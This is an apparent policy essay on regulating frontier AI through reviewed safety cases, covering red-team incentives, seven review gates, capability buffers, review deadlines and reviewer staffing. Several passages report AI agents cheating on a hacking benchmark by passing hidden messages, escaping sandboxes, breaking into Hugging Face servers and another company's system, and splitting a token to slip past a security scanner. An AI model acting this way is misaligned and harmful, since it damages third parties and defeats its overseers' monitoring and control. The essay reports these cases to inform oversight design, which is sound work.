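A team whose only job is to object may produce a long list of trivial complaints. For example, it might submit 50 jailbreaks against a safety case that already assumes some jailbreaks will succeed and relies on monitoring to catch them. The regulator could limit each team to its five strongest objections and require it to say which claim each one defeats and how that could lead to serious harm. The regulator should also pay each team a fixed fee, so that teams can't earn more by raising more objections.

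Temporary teams may also never learn whether they were right. Someone who leaves after three weeks won't hear that the developer disproved their main objection, or that a flaw they dismissed caused an incident a year later. Reviewers can't improve much without this information. The regulator should send every member the developer's answers and the final decision, then a follow-up report after a year.

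The regulator could also occasionally give the same case to two teams that work separately. Suppose one finds 12 serious flaws, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. If the teams are independent, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. The estimate would be too low if the teams shared a blind spot, but it would still give them some idea of how much they miss.

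Leaks are a greater danger with changing teams because more people see each developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators work on computers managed by the developer, that the developer limit what evaluators can take away, and that evaluators wait for a period before joining a competitor. US law makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A year may be too long for someone who spent three weeks on a case, so the regulator could apply the longest waiting periods only to those who saw the most valuable secrets. Drawing each team from a vetted group of 30 people would also be safer than recruiting strangers for every case.

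Finally, nobody may be left to check that the developer fixes what the team found. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public report on its work at Anthropic describes no formal process for cases where the company refused to fix a weakness. Anthropic did act quickly on some serious findings, but a regulator can't count on that. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each developer make a senior employee responsible for responding to findings and publish its progress.

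The regulator should also assign every objection to one of its own staff before the team disbands. That person would track the developer's promises and could call back the reviewer who found the flaw for a day to test the repair. A developer might fix only the exact example in the report, and someone who had not found the flaw could easily miss that the underlying weakness remains.

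## Review points from training to release

A review held just before release may come too late to prevent some harms. By then, the model could already have done damage from inside the company, or someone could have stolen its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run it.

A regulator could set review gates at seven points: before a large training run, during training, before internal deployment, before limited outside access, before general release, before the developer publishes the weights, and after a material change. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows why a gate at release alone would come too late.

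### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model's actions can affect. Many sandboxes had no direct internet access but could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents running on these models began leaving each other messages in Artifactory on May 12. Two weeks later, one agent used the service to reach the internet.

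An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not know how significant it was. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

In one of the tests, ExploitGym, a model has to break into flawed software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck looked for answers on other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On July 10 they found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. Over the next few days they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some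 private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward objects to calling the agent "rogue" because it was cheating at a task it had been given. OpenAI's account mostly supports his description. But Hugging Face suffered the same break-in either way, and a review required only before release would not have prevented it, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

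A review of OpenAI's public products would not have helped much either, because OpenAI ran these tests without many of the safeguards in those products. It later found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym. It also estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

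Meta had the same problem as OpenAI. In August, it disclosed that a model it was still developing had hacked another company's system after an outside testing firm set up the test wrongly and left the model with internet access (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

### Before a large training run

Before training starts, there is no model to test, so a safety case has to rest on forecasts. The developer can show how its earlier models scored on dangerous tasks and estimate how a larger one will score. It can also describe how it will secure its computers, monitor the training, and decide when to stop.

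The forecast could be badly wrong, especially if the developer has changed its training method. A reviewer should therefore use it mainly to decide which precautions must be ready. If the new model could plausibly break out of a sandbox, the developer needs a stronger sandbox before training starts, even if it thinks a breakout is unlikely.

A review before training could in principle prevent every later harm, including theft, because it can stop the model from being built. Like a nuclear hold point, it comes before the developer has committed most of its money. A delay can still be expensive if the developer has already rented the chips. In a hypothetical case, leaving 100,000 chips idle at $2 an hour each would cost $4.8 million a day, though the developer could reduce the loss by using them for something else.

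### Capability buffers

Developers update their models often, so a safety case that covered only one version would soon be out of date. A safety case can cover some updates if it includes a capability buffer, which is a gap between what the model can do now and the level of ability at which the safety argument would fail.

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues has one buffer for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and another for further training. The second is set at 10% of the computing power used for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The wording is a little unclear, but the sensible reading is that further training beyond 10% uses up the buffer. Pre-training in the sketch takes 10²⁶ operations, so the limit would be 10²⁵.

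A reviewer could check a buffer with simple addition:

score today + measurement error + gain from training + gain from better tools < red line

Suppose a model scores 40 on a hacking test, and experts have set the red line at 60. The measurement could be off by 4 points, further training might add 5, and better tools might add 1 point a month. After a year the total would be 40 + 4 + 5 + 12 = 61, so the safety case can't cover a full year. After ten months it would be 59, so a ten-month case would be acceptable if the estimates are right.

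Those estimates are the weak point because computing power is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. A short training run focused on hacking could add more than 5 points. The developer should therefore repeat the test after each update and not rely only on the forecast.

A buffer also measures only a model's capabilities, so it can miss changes in how the model tends to behave. When OpenAI investigated the July incident, it found that complex cheating and unauthorized communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. A model could become more willing to break rules without any change in its hacking score. If a safety case relies on a model behaving well, the developer needs to retest that behavior after any further training.

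### During training

A developer can test a partly trained model at set points, such as after every tenth of the planned computing power, and examine what the model does during training. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used internet access only to complete its task. Even so, a reviewer would want to know about the first successful attempt before training continued.

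The most useful review point at this stage would come before the model can run code on computers it shares with other systems. OpenAI's agents started misusing Artifactory during training, and most of the later damage happened during safety tests. A regulator that assumed testing was safe and reviewed the model only afterward would have missed both. Dangerous-capability tests need their own safety argument, covering what the model could reach if it escaped.

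OpenAI's response to the incident gives some idea of what a delay costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model gets rewards for good results. The company said that its stricter security requirements had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that experts put the computing cost of investigating the incident at $4 million to $15 million.

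The incident was only one reason for the pause. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a different model, Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model with these capabilities can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted a large training run on August 28, after adding new safety requirements. By September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra did have critical capabilities. OpenAI was right to slow down before it was sure, and a regulator should likewise start a review when a developer cannot rule out such capabilities.

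Regulators shouldn't count on developers to pause voluntarily. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of models that became too powerful for it to control, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. A developer that pauses alone may fall behind less careful competitors. A review gate that applied to all developers would remove much of this disadvantage, at least within one country.

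### Before internal deployment

At this point the developer has a usable model and wants its staff to work with it. The risks include the model sabotaging code, copying its own weights to an outside server, or influencing how the company trains the next model. A delay keeps engineers on an older model, which may slow all of the company's research.

Anthropic introduced a gate of this kind for Mythos Preview. For 24 hours, the company kept the model out of internal tools that let it act on its own while specialists ran about a dozen sets of checks. For example, they tested whether the model would try to steal its own weights and replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

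The gate missed the most concerning behavior, which Anthropic saw only during later internal use. The company gave several reasons, including that the tests did not put the model through enough long tasks and that many of the worst behaviors are rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 responses. A test with 1,000 responses has less than a 10% chance of catching it:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

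It would take about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance. Anthropic still thought the gate was worth having and planned to repeat it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience with a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, someone told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on a public website because the task instructions said to. In another case, it split a password-like token into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognize it. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed these problems. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that could interrupt a whole session, and then restored limited access.

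A regulator should not expect one internal review to settle whether a model is safe. It could first allow a small group to use the model, with close monitoring and few permissions, then let the developer expand access after an agreed number of tasks without a serious failure. The developer would also have to show that it could shut the model off quickly.

### Limited outside access and general release

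Once staff have used a model for a while, the developer may give it to selected outsiders. Reviewers then have logs from real work, which are better evidence than tests alone. Reviewers can also still prevent widespread misuse, because almost nobody outside the company has the model yet. A delay could hurt people who would use the model for protection, such as security teams trying to fix flaws in their software before attackers find them.

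Public and restricted access can require different safety cases even for the same model. Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, but only a few trusted partners can use it. The case for Fable 5 has to show that the safeguards hold up when strangers make determined attempts to bypass them. The case for Mythos 5 depends mainly on whether Anthropic chose its partners well and whether those partners can prevent others from gaining access.

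The law also has to define when outside access begins. The online post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company's partners received Mythos Preview well before April 7, 2026, and that this triggered a duty under Anthropic's own policy to publish an updated discussion of risk. A regulator could avoid such disputes by tying the review to the point when the first person outside the company can use the model. Outside testers should count, since Meta's incident happened at a testing firm. Testers need early access to produce evidence for later reviews, so the review for their access should be a quick check that the test environment is secure.

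Reviewers have the most evidence at general release, because they can examine how outsiders used the model and which attacks got past its safeguards. General release also exposes the model to millions of people, some of whom will work hard to misuse it. But refusing release is hardest at this point, because customers are waiting and each week of delay costs revenue. If reviewers have raised their main objections at earlier review points, the developer will have had time to fix them.

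### Before publishing the weights

A developer that offers a model through its own website can add safeguards later or turn the model off, but it can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. Anyone can then remove the safeguards or train the model further, so a safety case that relies on filters, monitoring or careful choice of users no longer works.

Before publishing a model's weights, the developer would have to show that the model stays safe even after skilled people have tried to make it dangerous. Reviewers could give a team a copy of the weights, a realistic budget and several weeks to train the model for hacking or biological weapons work. They should also allow a large safety margin, because people will keep improving the published model with better tools for years and nobody can recall it.

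A delay keeps the model from researchers and small companies that want to study it or run it privately, but it also lets the developer learn from months of ordinary use before taking an irreversible step. The delay prevents less harm if a competitor has already published an equally capable model.

### After a material change

A model can become more dangerous without new training. For example, a developer might give it long-term memory, let it work unattended for a week, or connect it to a payment system. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are publishing the weights, adding a feature, and letting users fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes).

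That definition is good on new features but leaves a gap. It concerns how the developer deploys the model, so it doesn't clearly cover extra training that makes the same product much better at hacking. The developer could call the result an update rather than a new model. A regulator could close the gap by requiring a new review whenever any of the following happens:

- **The buffer runs out.** The case reaches its expiry date, additional training passes 10% of the original computing power, or a test score rises faster than the developer forecast.
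- **The setting changes.** The model gets tools, permissions or users that the safety case did not cover, or the developer removes a safeguard that the case relied on.
- **New evidence contradicts the case.** An incident, a new jailbreak or a result from a similar model shows that an important claim may be false.

The developer should measure changes from the last version that reviewers accepted, not from the last update. Otherwise it could make ten updates that each use 5% of the original computing power, for a total of 50%, and never need a review. Like nuclear inspectors, reviewers would examine only the claims that a change affects. If a developer adds memory, reviewers might recheck the argument that the model cannot plan across sessions, but not the biological weapons tests.

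A planned change must pass review before users get the new version, and they can keep using the old one in the meantime. If new evidence of danger emerges about a model already in use, the developer may have to restrict it while reviewers investigate.

### Gates and notices in current rules

Most existing rules require a developer to notify the government by a certain date. They don't create review gates, because the developer can continue without waiting for anyone else to complete a review.

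The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring a model to pass a review before it proceeds. Companies that sign this voluntary code run lighter tests at chosen points in a model's life and a full risk assessment before putting it on the market, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the full process also applies before a significant update. The signatories themselves judge whether a model's risks are acceptable and must decide on that basis whether to continue developing, releasing or using it, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

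| Rule | When it applies | Gate or notice |
|---|---|---|
| EU code: report on each model | By the time the model goes on the EU market, with up to 15 more business days for the full report in some cases | Notice to the AI Office, after a gate that the developer controls |
| California's Senate Bill 53: public report | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | Notice |
| California's Senate Bill 53: summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Notice |
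| July FRONTIER Act: public report | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | Notice |
| July FRONTIER Act: summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the Under Secretary agrees to | Notice |
| July FRONTIER Act: registration | Before a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, with yearly renewal | Gate, but only for paperwork |

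Registration under the FRONTIER Act would require a company to identify itself, its major owners and its contacts, and to pay a fee, but not to provide any evidence that a model is safe.

The internal-use summaries are valuable because they cover models the public has never heard of, but they would probably not have prevented the July incident. Only 60 days passed between the agents' first message in Artifactory and the first code they ran on Hugging Face's servers. A summary sent at the end of June would have fallen within that period, but the people writing it might not have known about the message board or understood what it meant. The bill also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. OpenAI did not make the connection to Hugging Face until July 20, so that report would have come after the damage.

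A public report published at release helps outsiders judge the developer's decision, but they can't object in time to change it. A law could bring this process closer to pre-release approval by requiring the report several weeks earlier and giving a reviewer the power to ask for changes.

### One model at every gate

The table follows a hypothetical model, Model K, through all seven gates. Its developer wants to show that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. The red line is a score of 60 on the hacking test described earlier, which has a measurement error of 4 points.

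| Gate | What reviewers learn | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer forecasts a score of 35 to 50, but its sandboxes share a package service with other systems | Training may start once the developer separates them |
| During training | The model scores 30 halfway through and has escaped its sandbox twice | Pause for a week to fix the flaw and search the logs for other escapes |
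| Before internal deployment | The finished model scores 40, and its monitor catches 48 of 50 planted sabotage attempts | Fifty engineers may use it for a month, but not on the company's security systems |
| Before limited outside access | Logs of 200,000 internal responses show six attempts to get around restrictions, all of which the monitor stopped | Twenty security companies may use it |
| Before general release | The companies find a jailbreak, and the developer fixes it | Accept the case for ten months |
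| Before publishing the weights | A team removes the safeguards in a day, and further training raises the score to 58 | Refuse, because 58 plus the measurement error is 62 |
| After a change | Six months after release, an update adds long-term memory and 8% more training, and the score rises to 53 | Hold the update for a new review, and keep the old version available |

The extra training in the last row is below the 10% limit. The update needs a review anyway because memory was outside the stated setting, and because the developer had forecast a score of no more than 51 by then.

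Seven full reviews of every model would be impractical. Five developers that each produced three models a year would need up to 105 gate decisions, not counting updates, and many would cover several kinds of risk. Reviewers could instead work from one safety case that the developer keeps extending. Full reviews should come before internal deployment and before general release, with a third for the few models whose weights a developer wants to publish. At the other gates, government staff could check a short list of conditions, such as whether the sandbox is separate from other systems and whether the latest score is within the forecast. They would order a deeper review only if a condition failed.

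## Time limits on review and the pace of model releases

The time limit on a review must be long enough for reviewers to find the flaws in a safety case, but a decision is of little use if the developer has already moved on to another model.

### The parts of a review clock

The clock should start only when the developer has submitted a complete case. Otherwise a developer could send a short summary on the first day and the evidence on the eightieth. But the regulator could then put off the start by repeatedly asking for one more document, so the completeness check needs its own short limit, such as ten days.

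If the time limit on a review keeps running while the reviewer waits for evidence, the developer can use up the reviewer's time by answering slowly, for example by taking three weeks to send monitoring logs. But if every question pauses the time limit, the reviewer can gain time by asking trivial ones. One solution is to pause it only for evidence that the developer should have included in its original submission.

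If the regulator misses its deadline, the law could treat the safety case as approved, treat it as refused, or send it to a more senior official. American drug law takes the first approach, letting a company begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies to the FDA unless the agency objects. This keeps an overloaded agency from blocking research, but a frontier developer could exploit the same rule by submitting more documents than reviewers can read in time.

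Treating silence as refusal is safer, but it lets the regulator block a model without giving a reason. For a major release, the best default is probably to escalate the decision to a named official, who would have a week or two to accept the case, reject it, or publish a new date and the reason for the delay. The model would stay unreleased in the meantime. For a minor update, silence could reasonably mean approval, because the reviewers have already accepted most of the argument.

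### Drug, offshore and nuclear clocks

Existing regulators make different choices about most of these parts, but none of the four in the table treats silence as approval.

| Review | What starts the clock | Time limit | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, new drugs | The end of a 60-day completeness check | 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs | The company keeps waiting |
| UK offshore | Submission | 180 days for production installations, 90 for other installations and for material changes | The operator may not go ahead without acceptance |
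| Australian offshore | Submission | 90 days for a new safety case, 30 for a revision | The regulator must accept, reject or set a new timetable |
| UK nuclear design | A start date agreed with the applicant | No legal limit, and about five years in practice | The design stays unaccepted |

The FDA had no time limits on new drug applications until Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in 1992. Under the Act, drug companies pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and the agency promises to decide most applications by set deadlines. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, and that no law requires the FDA to meet its deadlines.

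The FDA's current promises are in *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*. At least two months before applying, the company normally meets the reviewers to agree on what a complete application will contain. Once the company applies, the FDA has 60 days to check the application and can refuse an incomplete one. It promises to decide 90% of the applications it accepts on time. If the company submits major new information, the FDA can extend the deadline by three months, but only once in each round of review.

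The FDA can meet its deadline without approving a drug, because a letter explaining what is wrong with the application also counts as a decision. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* covers applications from fiscal year 2024 for drugs with a new active ingredient and for new biological products. The agency decided 38 of 40 priority applications on time, and 27 of the 29 standard applications that had come due.

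The FDA has since met its deadlines less consistently. RBC Capital Markets found that the agency missed 11% of them in the third quarter of 2025, up from an average of 4%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (2025). Only a few dozen drugs come due each quarter, so two or three late decisions could explain much of the increase. RBC also cited strain inside the agency, including staffing problems.

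Britain's offshore regulator has a much tighter schedule. HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) divides a 90-day assessment into steps:

- **Days 2 to 15.** A manager reads the safety case and returns it if it has little chance of acceptance.
- **Days 16 to 40.** Specialists read the parts assigned to them and raise issues.
- **Days 17 to 59.** The operator answers.
- **Days 60 to 85.** The specialists finish assessing the answers, and a manager recommends a decision.
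- **Days 86 to 90.** A senior official decides.

The review period keeps running while the operator answers questions, so a slow answer uses up time that both sides need. Halfway through, a manager checks whether the work is on schedule and can propose an extension, but the operator has to agree to it. The operator has a good reason to agree, because refusing would risk a rejection. An AI regulator could copy this schedule almost unchanged.

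Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, can extend its review time without the operator's consent. If it cannot decide within the limit, it has to say so and propose a new timetable, according to its *Safety cases and validation*. This is close to escalation, except that the case stays with the same agency. NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Lifecycle Management* warns operators that rejections and requests for more information can cause delays, and tells them to submit well in advance. *Australia's Offshore Energy Industry Performance Report 2025*, also from NOPSEMA, reports that the agency accepted 93 safety cases in 2025, about one every four days, up from 73 the year before. This shows that a specialized regulator can handle a steady flow of cases, but not how many it decided on time.

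### What deadlines do to decisions

A deadline might make reviewers efficient or careless. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) provides the best-known evidence. It compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadline with those it approved at other times. A drug counted as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label.

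The original paper found such problems in 14% of the deadline drugs and 3% of the others. The FDA said it could not replicate these numbers. One of its officials also said that the vast majority of new drugs get approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's records also lacked many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline (about 13) had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others (about 11). A gap this large would seldom arise by chance, but reclassifying a few drugs would change it noticeably.

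A later paper, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), added more drugs and more controls. It first showed that the deadlines changed when the FDA acted. After the agency adopted a six-month limit for priority drugs, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to get approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. The approval rate had no such peak before the limit.

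The paper then examined 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. It adjusted for the disease, the company's experience, the drug's priority and how many treatments already existed. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the second figure probably depends on a small number of drugs.

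Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Nardinelli also disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that the 2012 paper contained clear data errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting for both, they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

Both sides agree that decisions pile up just before the deadline, but whether this has harmed patients remains uncertain. Carpenter linked approval just before the deadline to later safety problems, but this link could arise because difficult drugs take longer to review and are also more dangerous. That can't easily explain the whole pattern, because his comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably difficult too. Still, the groups could differ in other ways because drugs weren't assigned to them at random.

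The proposed mechanism is plausible because an agency close to a deadline can see exactly what it will lose by being late, including political support for its fees, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. The 2012 paper suggests that the FDA cuts short its work on labels and risk-management plans, which it settles near the end of a review. An AI regulator might similarly spend the last days of a review deciding who gets access and what the developer must monitor. Reviewers should settle those conditions earlier. The FDA already aims to tell companies, six to eight weeks before a decision is due, which follow-up studies it expects.

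Removing formal deadlines would not necessarily stop the rush. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) examined drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators gave 18.64% of their approvals in December, more than double the average for other months, although no rule required them to finish by the end of the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays.

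The drugs approved in a hurry had more reports of serious harm, even after the researchers allowed for the type of disease and the drug's novelty. The problem was worse in years when an agency had approved few drugs before December. Cohen and colleagues think that officials were rushing to finish pending reviews. They also note that faster approval helps some patients, a benefit they could not measure.

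They propose that regulators spread approvals more evenly over the year, or hold back some drugs approved in busy periods for a second review. An AI regulator could adopt the second idea with little extra work by having a new reviewer spend two days on a random sample of the safety cases accepted in the final week before a deadline. If these second reviewers found more flaws in these cases than in ones accepted earlier, the review period would be too short or the team too small.

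### How often developers release models

Three leading developers announced 18 main releases between them in 2025.

| Developer | Releases in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3-mini (January), GPT-4.5 (February), GPT-4.1 (April), o3 with o4-mini (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) | 7 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Claude Opus 4 with Sonnet 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (August), Sonnet 4.5 (September), Haiku 4.5 (October), Opus 4.5 (November) | 6 |
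| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro (February), Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), Gemini 2.5 Flash (April), Gemini 3 Pro (November), Gemini 3 Flash (December) | 5 |

This count is conservative because it leaves out models with downloadable weights, coding versions, some smaller variants, and upgrades that kept the same version number. Only GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 began a new whole-number generation of a company's main model. The other releases were updates, cheaper models or models from a separate line. Version numbers are a poor guide to danger, though, because a developer can release a much more capable model with only a small increase in the version number.

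The pace was similarly fast in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and its successor, Fable 5, was available by June 12, according to Sexton. That month, OpenAI gave selected customers GPT-5.6 Sol while GPT-5.5 was already on the market.

Review periods in other industries look long compared with the time between model releases. Suppose OpenAI had submitted a safety case for GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, the day it released the model. A 90-day offshore review would have ended on November 5, a week before GPT-5.1 appeared. An FDA priority review, including the 60-day check, would have ended in April 2026, four months after GPT-5.2 appeared. Even Australia's 30-day limit for revisions is slightly longer than the 29 days between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

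DeepMind expected its scheming safety case to hold for about four months, so a 90-day review would have used up three-quarters of that time. To solve this, regulators need to work faster and developers need to write safety cases with larger capability buffers, so that each decision stays useful for longer.

Review can delay each release without reducing the number of releases, so the comparison makes review look more disruptive than it would be. If every model reaches the public 90 days later, the developer can still release six a year, because it can train the next model while reviewers examine the last. The public would use slightly older models, and the developer would earn its revenue later.

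An AI regulator would need a rule for when a developer submits a safety case for a new model while the case for its old one is still under review. Britain's offshore regulator does not let an operator submit two safety cases for the same installation at once. For AI, the simplest rule would be to let the developer choose which case continues, and to carry over any findings that apply to both.

### How many reviewers the work would take

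The length of a review also depends on how many people are available to do it. As an illustration, suppose six developers each have four releases a year that need review, and each review takes the four person-months that outsiders spent on DeepMind's safety case:

6 × 4 × 4 = 96 person-months a year

That workload would take eight full-time reviewers. If each release needed separate safety cases for four kinds of risk, the work would take 32 reviewers. Reviews ten times as deep as the DeepMind one would take 80, even with a single safety case for each release.

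It is plausible to assume a review ten times as deep as the DeepMind review. The FDA reported in 2025 that it spends an average of 7,849 staff hours on each application for a new kind of drug. Based on the FDA's 2,080-hour working year, that is about 45 person-months, or 11 times as much as the DeepMind review.

Eight reviewers would be enough only if they were never ill, never took a holiday and always had exactly one case waiting. In reality some weeks would bring three cases and others none, and time lost in an empty week can't help in a busy one. A simple model of a queue shows how much this matters. It assumes that one team works on one case at a time, and that both the arrival of cases and the length of reviews vary randomly. The average wait before a review starts is then:

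load / (1 − load) × average length of a review

The load is the share of the team's capacity that the cases use. At 80% load, the average wait is four times the length of a review, and at 95% it is 19 times. The next table applies this to the 24 cases a year in the illustration, assuming the whole team works together on each case.

| Reviewers | Load | Average wait before review starts | Cases not finished within 90 days |
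|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually almost all |
| 9 | 89% | 108 days | 48% |
| 10 | 80% | 49 days | 23% |
| 12 | 67% | 20 days | 5% |
| 16 | 50% | 8 days | Under 1% |

The regulator would need 12 reviewers instead of eight to finish 90% of cases within 90 days. The FDA promises to finish the same share of its reviews, but with a longer deadline. With 12 reviewers, each would have no case to work on about a third of the time, on average. This spare time would keep the queue short, though a finance ministry might see it as waste. Reviewers could use it to check old decisions or test models already in use.

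A small team is also vulnerable to staff shortages. If resignations and illness reduced ten reviewers to the equivalent of about eight and a half, the load would rise to around 95% of capacity, and the average wait would grow from seven weeks to about nine months.

This model of waiting times is crude. Real waits would be shorter if developers booked their review dates in advance, and halved if every review took the same time. They would be longer if developers released AI models in clusters, as they tend to when one company answers another's release. The waiting-time model also assumes that ten people can finish four person-months of work in 12 days, which is optimistic. A hundred people couldn't finish a deep review, which takes 40 person-months, in 12 days, because much of the work has to happen in order. A team of ten would take about four months, however many teams the regulator had.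 If the limit is 90 days, a deep review has to begin before the AI model is finished.

### Early submission

Much of a safety case, such as the possible paths to harm and the planned tests, does not depend on the finished model. Reviewers could raise objections to these parts during training and spend the final weeks on the test results.

Other regulators have begun to engage with companies earlier. The FDA has a pilot program for certain new uses of existing drugs, in which a company submits most of its application about two months before it submits the final study reports. The review clock starts only when the second part arrives, but the agency aims to decide at least a month sooner than usual, according to FDA Law Blog's *The FDA PDUFA VII Goals Letter (FY 2023-2027)*. In Australia, new offshore rules introduced a scheme for operators to discuss a facility's design with the regulator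 early (Australian Government, 2024).

Early submission lets reviewers start sooner but doesn't reduce their total work, so it would do little for a team that was already too small. Some of the work would be wasted when a developer abandoned a model or changed its plans. As with year-round supervision, someone who wasn't involved in the earlier review should also read the final version.

### Reviewing only what changed

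Reviewers can save more time by not repeating work. Under Britain's offshore guidance, specialists don't have to reassess information they have already accepted, and Australia gives revised cases a third of the time it gives new ones. The FDA takes two months instead of six to reconsider a rejected application when the company had only minor problems to fix.

Suppose that half of the 24 AI releases in the illustration were updates that each took one person-month to review instead of four. The yearly review work would fall from 96 person-months to 60, and with ten reviewers the average wait would drop from 49 days to about ten.

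Offshore operators in Britain must review their entire safety case at least every five years because small changes can add up. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* states that a revision for a material change does not restart the five-year count. Five years would be far too long for AI. A full review every year, regardless of any smaller reviews in between, would be a reasonable starting point.

### Tiers by risk

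A regulator can also allow more time to review dangerous models than harmless ones. Britain's time limits for offshore installations are similar, with production installations getting twice as long as others. The FDA's priority system instead gives the shortest reviews to the drugs expected to improve most on existing treatments, even though reviewers may have the least experience with them.

AI developers would no doubt ask for a similar fast track for their most useful models, but these are often the most capable and so potentially the most dangerous. It would make more sense to reserve the fast track for models that are clearly weaker than one the regulator has already accepted. A small, cheap model might need only a two-week check that it really is weaker.

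The regulator, not the developer, should assign each model's tier, and should be able to move a model to a slower tier if a test gives a surprising result. Tiers shorten the queue only if most models go into the fast one. If cautious officials put every model in the slowest tier, assigning tiers would add a step without saving any time.

### Fees that fund staff

If the regulator has too few reviewers, the most direct remedy is to charge developers fees. The FDA collected $1.46 billion in drug fees in fiscal year 2025, and fees paid for about three-quarters of the cost of its drug review program. Each full-time position cost an average of about $236,000. At that rate, the 12 reviewers in the table would cost $2.8 million a year, or less than $120,000 per release. Even a team of 120 would cost about $28 million a year, which is nearly twice CAISI's budget but only about $1.2 million per release.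 AI specialists would expect higher pay, but developers could easily afford that too.

Hiring reviewers takes time even when the money is available. Under its current fee agreement, the FDA committed to hiring 352 people from fiscal year 2023 to 2027, and it had hired 275 by September 2025. It hired 100 in fiscal year 2024 but only 24 the next year. An AI regulator would have to recruit from a much smaller pool, so the fees should start at least a year before the time limits on review take effect.

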